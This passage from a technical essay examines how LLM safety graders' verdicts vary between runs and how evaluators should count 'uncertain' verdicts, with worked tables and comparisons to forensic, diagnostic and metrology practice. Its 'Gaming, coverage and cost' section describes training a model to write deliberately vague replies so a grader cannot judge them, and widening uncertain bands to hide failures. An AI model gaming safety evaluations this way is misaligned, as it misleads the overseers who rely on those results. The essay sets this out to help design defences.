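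The figures therefore measure category changes in only one direction. They count images that the first group diagnosed and for which the second withheld a diagnosis, but omit the reverse, which should be equally common. For the abdominal scans, two single models disagreed on 4.1% of images. The second group withheld a diagnosis for about 2.5% of the images that the first group diagnosed. If each group diagnosed 90% of the images, changes in both directions would total 4.4%, slightly more than for single models. The paper's conclusion that withholding "eliminates measurable multiplicity" is right about contradictions, but on these figures withholding may not have reduced category changes.

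A more accurate classifier reduced instability without withholding any verdicts. In a separate experiment with 500 more models, Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one from the same family. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed.

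### What is known about language model judges

No published study appears to have given a safety grader an "uncertain" option and measured how the option affects its verdicts on identical re-runs, though several studies of language model judges come close.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a judge that gives a probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. In five passes over a set of graded chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every one of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so reporting "uncertain" for averages in that range would have withheld them all. The study used only two labels, and it doesn't show how many items would have changed between a verdict and "uncertain" if the range had been applied to each pass separately. Some probably would have, because most of the probabilities differed at least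 slightly between passes. Under one set of instructions, only 4.2% were identical all five times.

Yorke's results seem to support a third label more strongly. When the judge gave only a label instead of reasoning first, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the share of outcomes that changed on a re-run fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. Direct reversals almost disappeared. Yorke's experiment can't show whether the extra ties made the judge more stable, because the label-only instructions also dropped the requirements to reason in writing, write a reference answer and look for errors.

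Widening the definition of a tie while keeping the judge's verdicts the same lowered the rate of changed outcomes only to 19.3%, so most of the improvement in the label-only setup probably came from something other than the extra ties. Yorke's results are at most suggestive for safety graders, since comparing two answers is a different task from grading safety.

Merging labels removes a boundary across which verdicts can change. In 43 of the 69 reviews with mixed verdicts in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the disagreement was about which of two misleading labels applied. Merging those two labels would leave at most 26 reviews with mixed verdicts, or 3.4% instead of 8.9%. Larsen's flip rate also fell after three labels were merged into two. The middle labels in these studies described specific behavior and didn't mean "uncertain", but the boundaries around them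 produced changes in the same way.

Withholding verdicts unless a panel is unanimous can produce perfect agreement between runs without any sign of accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a panel of language models that predicts which of two versions of a product will do better in a trial with real users. The panel answers only if it is unanimous, so it withholds most of its verdicts. Its answers matched those from an earlier run in all 31 comparable cases, although the two runs used panels of different sizes and different background information. Yet its agreement with the real results, corrected for chance, was −0.10, slightly worse than guessing. The sample was too small to prove that the panel has no skill, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

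Testing this directly on safety graders would take little compute. An evaluator could run the grader on a stored set of replies several times with two labels and several times with three, and count contradictions, category changes and withheld verdicts separately. The calculations above can't replace this test for a prompted judge, because adding "uncertain" to its instructions may change how it reasons. The judge might use the new label only for close calls, or it might also use it for clear cases on some runs and not on others.

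## How to count and report uncertain verdicts

Once a grader can withhold its verdict, the published unsafe rate depends on how the evaluator counts the withheld items. That choice can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose a grader labels 500 responses from each of two models:

| Model | Unsafe | Uncertain | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 430 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 450 |

The evaluator can drop the uncertain responses, count them all as safe, count them all as unsafe, or report a range:

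| Treatment of uncertain responses | Model A | Model B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30/460 = 6.5% | 45/495 = 9.1% | A |
| Count them as safe | 30/500 = 6.0% | 45/500 = 9.0% | A |
| Count them as unsafe | 70/500 = 14.0% | 50/500 = 10.0% | B |
| Report the range | 6.0% to 14.0% | 9.0% to 10.0% | Neither |

### What each treatment assumes

Dropping the uncertain responses gives the same rate as assuming that they are unsafe exactly as often as the others. For model A, that means assuming that only two or three of the 40 are unsafe, which is odd for responses that the grader marked uncertain because they were close calls. If half of each model's uncertain responses are really unsafe, A's rate is 10.0% and B's is 9.5%, so B is the safer model.

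The order reverses at the share x for which both models have the same number of unsafe responses:

30 + 40x = 45 + 5x, so x = 15/35, or about 43%

If fewer than 43% of the uncertain responses are unsafe, A is safer, and if more are, B is. (This assumes that x is the same for both models, which it may not be.)

Counting all uncertain verdicts as safe, or all as unsafe, makes an extreme but obvious assumption. Qwen3Guard does this with "controversial" content, which its loose mode counts as safe and its strict mode counts as unsafe. A cautious filter may need to count uncertain verdicts as unsafe, but doing so gives a poor estimate of how often a model is unsafe.

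The range requires no assumption about the uncertain responses. With U unsafe and W withheld verdicts among N responses, it runs from U/N to (U + W)/N. Dropping the uncertain responses always gives a rate within this range. The range's width is W/N, the share of responses without a verdict, so it is 8 percentage points for A, which has 92% coverage, and 1 point for B, which has 99%.

This range covers only what the withheld verdicts could turn out to be on these 500 responses, and is valid only if the other verdicts are correct, so it isn't a confidence interval. A larger test won't narrow it if the grader keeps withholding the same share of verdicts. To also account for the choice of prompts, the evaluator can report a range from the lower 95% limit of the low end to the upper 95% limit of the high end. A's range then runs from 3.9% to 17.0%, and B's from 6.5% to 12.6%.

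B's original range lies entirely inside A's. A could be 4 points safer than B, with 30 unsafe responses against 50, or 5 points less safe, with 70 against 45. The evaluator can't rank the two models without learning more about A's 40 uncertain responses.

Weng and colleagues published a range of this kind for a judge whose answers their software often couldn't read. When they reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, Gemini 3 Flash gave malformed answers in 153 of 735 comparisons. When they left these out, the rewording changed verdicts 7.6 percentage points more often than the baseline. Counting every malformed answer as a changed verdict raised the figure to 26.6 points. The low end should arguably count the malformed answers as unchanged instead of dropping them, which by the same arithmetic gives about 5.8 points.

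### A pass mark inside the range

A range also gives a simple rule for deciding whether a model passes. The model passes if the high end is within the limit and fails if the low end is above it. If the limit falls between the two, the result is "not determined".

With a maximum of 8%, B fails and A's result depends on the uncertain responses. With a maximum of 15% both models pass, and with 5% both fail, however the uncertain responses are resolved, so an evaluator may not need to resolve them.

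The earlier example was a model that sat exactly on a 5% pass mark and passed in 57% of runs. Withholding the 30 borderline verdicts would give a range of about 2% to 8%, and the result would be "not determined" in almost every run. Some instability would remain because items can still move into and out of "uncertain". The ends of the range therefore shift a little between runs, and an end close to the pass mark can still cross it.

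"Not determined" describes the evidence, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model. The most direct next step is for people to review the 40 uncertain responses, and they may not have to read them all. An 8% limit allows 40 unsafe responses, and the grader has already found 30 in model A. Reviewers can stop once they find 11 more, because the model has then failed, or once they judge 30 to be safe, because it can then no longer fail. If half of the uncertain responses are unsafe, reviewers will read about 22 on average.

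If the evaluator rewrites an unclear policy to resolve the doubt, all 500 responses from both models need regrading, because the new wording may also change verdicts that looked clear.

When neither step is possible before the decision is due, the evaluator can, as a precaution, treat the model as having failed until someone settles the question. The arithmetic is the same as counting uncertain responses as unsafe, but the published result should still read "not determined" so that readers can tell a provisional restriction from a demonstrated failure.

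### Developers that could not rule out a danger

Anthropic applied such a default to a whole model in May 2025. Its safety policy has increasingly strict levels of protection, and requires the third for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule this out. It therefore released the model with the third-level protections as a provisional measure and continued evaluating it. It ruled out the need for these protections for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

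OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It did so without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for that rating.

Both companies were weighing expert judgment and many tests of what a model can do, rather than counting uncertain verdicts. But the same burden of proof can apply to uncertain verdicts, since both companies chose the stricter treatment when they had no clear answer.

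Safeguards applied as a precautionary default can get in the way of legitimate users, such as biologists. A developer that has already accepted the safeguards also has less reason to run the expensive test that would show whether they were necessary. A deadline for resolving the question would help with this second problem.

### How other fields count inconclusive results

Forensic examiners may answer "inconclusive" when they compare two cartridge cases and can't tell whether the same gun fired them. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the US president, had to decide how to count these answers in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). In a study it relied on, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly excluded a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times, and found the other 735 comparisons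 inconclusive. The error rate depends heavily on the treatment:

- 22/2,178, or 1.0%, if an inconclusive answer counts as correct
- 22/1,443, or 1.5%, if the calculation leaves it out
- 757/2,178, or 34.8%, if it counts as an error

The council chose 1.5%, reasoning that evidence against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. Similarly, a developer who uses only clear verdicts as training labels can measure the grader's errors on those verdicts alone. But this reasoning doesn't justify ignoring responses with uncertain verdicts when measuring how often a tested model is unsafe.

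The same study shows how unrepresentative withheld answers can be. Of its 746 inconclusive answers, 735 concerned cartridge cases from different guns, and 11 came from the 1,090 comparisons of cases from the same gun. Dropping the inconclusive answers therefore removed a third of the different-gun comparisons but only 1% of the same-gun comparisons.

Medical researchers have the same problem with scans that are too blurred to read. The usual table for a diagnostic test has two rows, for positive and negative results, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. *Use of 3×2 Tables with an Intention to Diagnose Approach to Assess Clinical Performance of Diagnostic Tests* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) recommends adding a third row for unreadable results. It counts an unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not.

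An evaluator could validate a safety grader in the same way. Imagine that people have labeled 500 responses, and the grader's verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

| Grader's verdict | People say unsafe | People say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 16 |
| Uncertain | 12 | 28 |
| Safe | 8 | 356 |

If the evaluator drops the uncertain row, the grader catches 80 of 88 unsafe responses (91%) and clears 356 of 372 safe ones (96%). Under the stricter method, it catches 80 of 100 (80%) and clears 356 of 400 (89%). A grader can't improve its figures under this method by marking hard cases uncertain.

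In the middle row, 12 of the 40 uncertain responses, or 30%, were unsafe. If the same share holds for the two models above, the unsafe rate is 8.4% for A and 9.3% for B, which makes A safer. However, the 95% interval for that share is about 18% to 45%, and B is safer if the share is above 43%. Even a validation set of 500 responses would leave some doubt about which model is safer, and those responses would also have to resemble the ones in the test.

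Under STARD 2015, a checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy, authors should state how they handled indeterminate results, but no particular method is required. Even stating the method would improve many safety evaluations.

Engineers who check manufactured parts against a tolerance have a rule for measurement noise. If a part must be no longer than 100 mm and the instrument isn't perfectly precise, a reading of 99.99 mm doesn't prove that the part is acceptable. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (2012), in *The Role of Measurement Uncertainty in Conformity Assessment*, describes a guard band, a safety margin between the tolerance and the stricter limit that the inspector actually applies:

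acceptance limit = tolerance limit − guard band

A common choice for the guard band is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. With normally distributed errors, a part exactly at the tolerance limit then passes 2.3% of the time, compared with 50% without a guard band.

For the model on the 5% pass mark, the grader's noise had a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. A guard band of 1.1 points would lower the acceptance limit to 3.9%, and the model would pass in about 2% of runs instead of 57%. But a model with a true rate of 3.9%, comfortably within the requirement, would pass only about half the time. With a second guard band above the pass mark, results between 3.9% and 6.1% would count as not determined.

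A test may need both a guard band, to allow for noise in the rate, and the range, to allow for missing verdicts. Model B's range ends at exactly 10.0%, so the model would pass a 10% limit under the simple rule but would not pass with any guard band.

### What Inspect does with a missing verdict

Many evaluators never deliberately choose how to count uncertain verdicts, because their software has a default. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Scoring Policy*, a scoring program can mark an item as "unscored" if it has no verdict, and Inspect then leaves the item out of the average. In the institute's example, one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict give an accuracy of 50%, because only the first two count.

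Failed outputs are treated differently depending on whether they came from the tested model or the grader. If the tested model doesn't answer in the requested format, Inspect's standard scorers mark the answer wrong and keep it in the total. If the grader's verdict is unreadable, the item is unscored, since the tested model shouldn't lose points for the grader's failure. An uncertain verdict fits neither case well, because the grader has worked properly and the doubt may come from the response, the policy the grader applies, or both.

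An evaluator who adds an "uncertain" label therefore has to decide how to record it. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* lists the default number for each label: 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct, and 0 for incorrect or for any word that Inspect doesn't recognize. Depending on the code, model A could get any of four unsafe rates:

| How the code records "uncertain" | Default effect | Model A's unsafe rate |
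|---|---|---|
| As unscored | Leaves it out | 6.5% |
| As partly correct | Counts it as half | 10.0% |
| As a new word, where 1 means unsafe | Counts it as safe | 6.0% |
| As a new word, where 1 means safe | Counts it as unsafe | 14.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the programmer chose to count unsafe responses or safe ones.

A judge can also return a label it wasn't offered. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documentation, the program then leaves the item unscored if the evaluator uses the standard instructions. It would therefore group an unoffered "uncertain" with gibberish. Scoring programs can record a reason for each missing verdict, and evaluators should use this to distinguish the two.

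Inspect reports how many items it scored and how many it didn't, which gives the coverage. This count can be misleading when runs are repeated. By default, Inspect averages only the runs that produced a verdict, so an item with one verdict and one missing verdict counts as fully scored. Suppose the grader withholds its verdict on each of model A's 40 uncertain responses in 80% of runs. Over five runs, each response has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of getting at least one verdict. About 27 of the 40 would then count as scored, and coverage would appear to be 97% instead of 92%.

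UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes other ways to combine runs. The "majority" rule returns a label if more than half of the runs agree on it, and otherwise leaves the item unscored. This is a much weaker test than requiring nine votes out of ten. With an odd number of runs and two labels, one label always has a majority, so every item gets scored. The "collect" rule keeps every verdict in a list, and a "frequency" measure reports how often each label occurred across runs. An evaluator who wants three categories can use these, provided that "uncertain" is its own label, not a missing value.

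### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance covers repeated runs more than missing verdicts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft of its voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. They point out that two systems can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time, and only the consistent failures can be located and fixed.

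The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items alongside the totals. Princeton proposes also publishing how much each item's result varies between runs.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan, published joint guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators run several trials per item and document how they combine the results, because a majority vote and an average measure different things. It also recommends checking LLM judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, keeping the judges' full output, and reporting confidence intervals or similar measures. The guidance mostly concerns tests of what models can do. It excludes testing of safeguards and doesn't give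 a rule for counting withheld verdicts.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has an appendix that, as the network notes, requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (whether the result is sound under test conditions) and external validity (whether it holds outside them). The chapter also asks developers to include a safety margin when they define which risks are acceptable, partly to allow for the limits of their evaluations. This margin resembles a guard band, although the code lets developers choose its size.

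So an evaluator could follow all these recommendations and still report model A as 6%, 6.5% or 14% unsafe.

### Gaming, coverage and cost

The most serious objection to an "uncertain" label is that evaluators could use it to hide failures. Suppose model B's developer widens the uncertain band so that 15 of the 45 unsafe verdicts become uncertain. If the developer then excludes uncertain responses from the calculation, B's unsafe rate falls from 9.1% to 6.3%, although the model hasn't changed.

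The range is harder to manipulate. Its low end falls from 9% to 6%, but its high end stays at 10%, because moving a response from "unsafe" to "uncertain" doesn't change the sum of the two. The developer therefore can't turn a failure into a pass, but can turn it into "not determined", as would happen here with an 8% limit. The developer gains little from this if the model remains restricted until someone resolves the doubt.

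A critic could do the reverse and move safe responses into "uncertain" to raise the high end. Fixing the rule in advance prevents both. The network's guidance describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their approach before collecting data. It also warns against adjusting a test on the same items that provide the final result, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For the same reason, it makes sense for evaluators to set the edges of an uncertain band using responses that don't count toward the final result.

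Even with a fixed rule for counting uncertain verdicts, a developer could train a model to write replies so vague that the grader can't decide whether they are safe. This would lower the measured unsafe rate unless the rule counts uncertain verdicts as unsafe. Readers can spot this only if the evaluator publishes each model's coverage, meaning the share of replies that received a definite verdict.

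Differences in coverage also make comparisons harder even when nobody is cheating. If the evaluator drops uncertain responses, A's rate is based on 460 responses and B's on 495, and the responses dropped for A are probably the hard cases. A curve that shows a grader's error rate at each level of coverage would let readers compare two graders at the same coverage. Weng and colleagues propose the Judge Card, a standard summary of a judge's reliability, and list the lack of such a curve among its limitations.

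Evaluators should also publish coverage for each hazard category, because all 40 of A's uncertain responses could come from a single one.

Another objection is that using only three labels loses information. If a verdict requires nine votes out of ten, a response with eight "unsafe" votes and one with five both become "uncertain". If the evaluator publishes the votes, readers can apply a stricter or looser rule themselves. Ayyagari recommends publishing the complete results of every run for this reason, along with the share of items whose verdict ever changed and the average two-run disagreement on those items.

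The second figure was between about 34% and 40% for all four judges. If the unsafe shares of the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it should be

(R + 1) / (3(R − 1))

where R is the number of runs. That gives 41% for ten runs and 50% for five, so the figure means little without R.

Vote shares can't replace the labels, however, because a filter has to block a response or let it through, so someone must turn the votes into a decision. A frozen classifier's votes never vary, so its score is more useful to publish.

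The remaining objection is cost. Ayyagari considers five runs of the judge cheap compared with training a model, but admits they are a real burden when judging is the main expense, as when someone is testing many versions of a prompt. Human review is even more expensive than repeated runs of the judge.

Some of this work is avoidable. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes a "cascade" of graders, which saves money as Jung and colleagues' method does, provided that the cheap graders flag their own doubtful cases. Reviewers can also stop once the remaining labels can't change whether the model passes, as with model A, or label only a random sample of the uncertain responses. The network's guidance mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses human labels on a sample to correct the grader's total.

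### A specimen entry

For model A, a short entry in a published evaluation might look like this. The details of the grader and the votes are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 500 prompts, one stored response to each |
| Grader | Prompted judge, pinned version, temperature zero, ten runs per response |
| Rule, fixed before the test | "Safe" or "unsafe" needs nine of ten votes; anything else is "uncertain" |
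| Verdicts | 30 unsafe, 40 uncertain, 430 safe |
| Failed or unreadable calls | None after retries |
| Coverage | 92% overall; listed separately for each hazard category |
| Unsafe rate on these responses | 6.0% to 14.0% |
| Allowing for the choice of prompts | 3.9% to 17.0% |
| Stability of the grader | 62 responses had mixed votes; two single runs disagree on 4.6% of responses |
| Result against a pass mark of 8% | Not determined |
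| Next step | Two reviewers read the uncertain responses; the model stays restricted until they finish |
| Published data | All ten votes and the judge's full output for each response |
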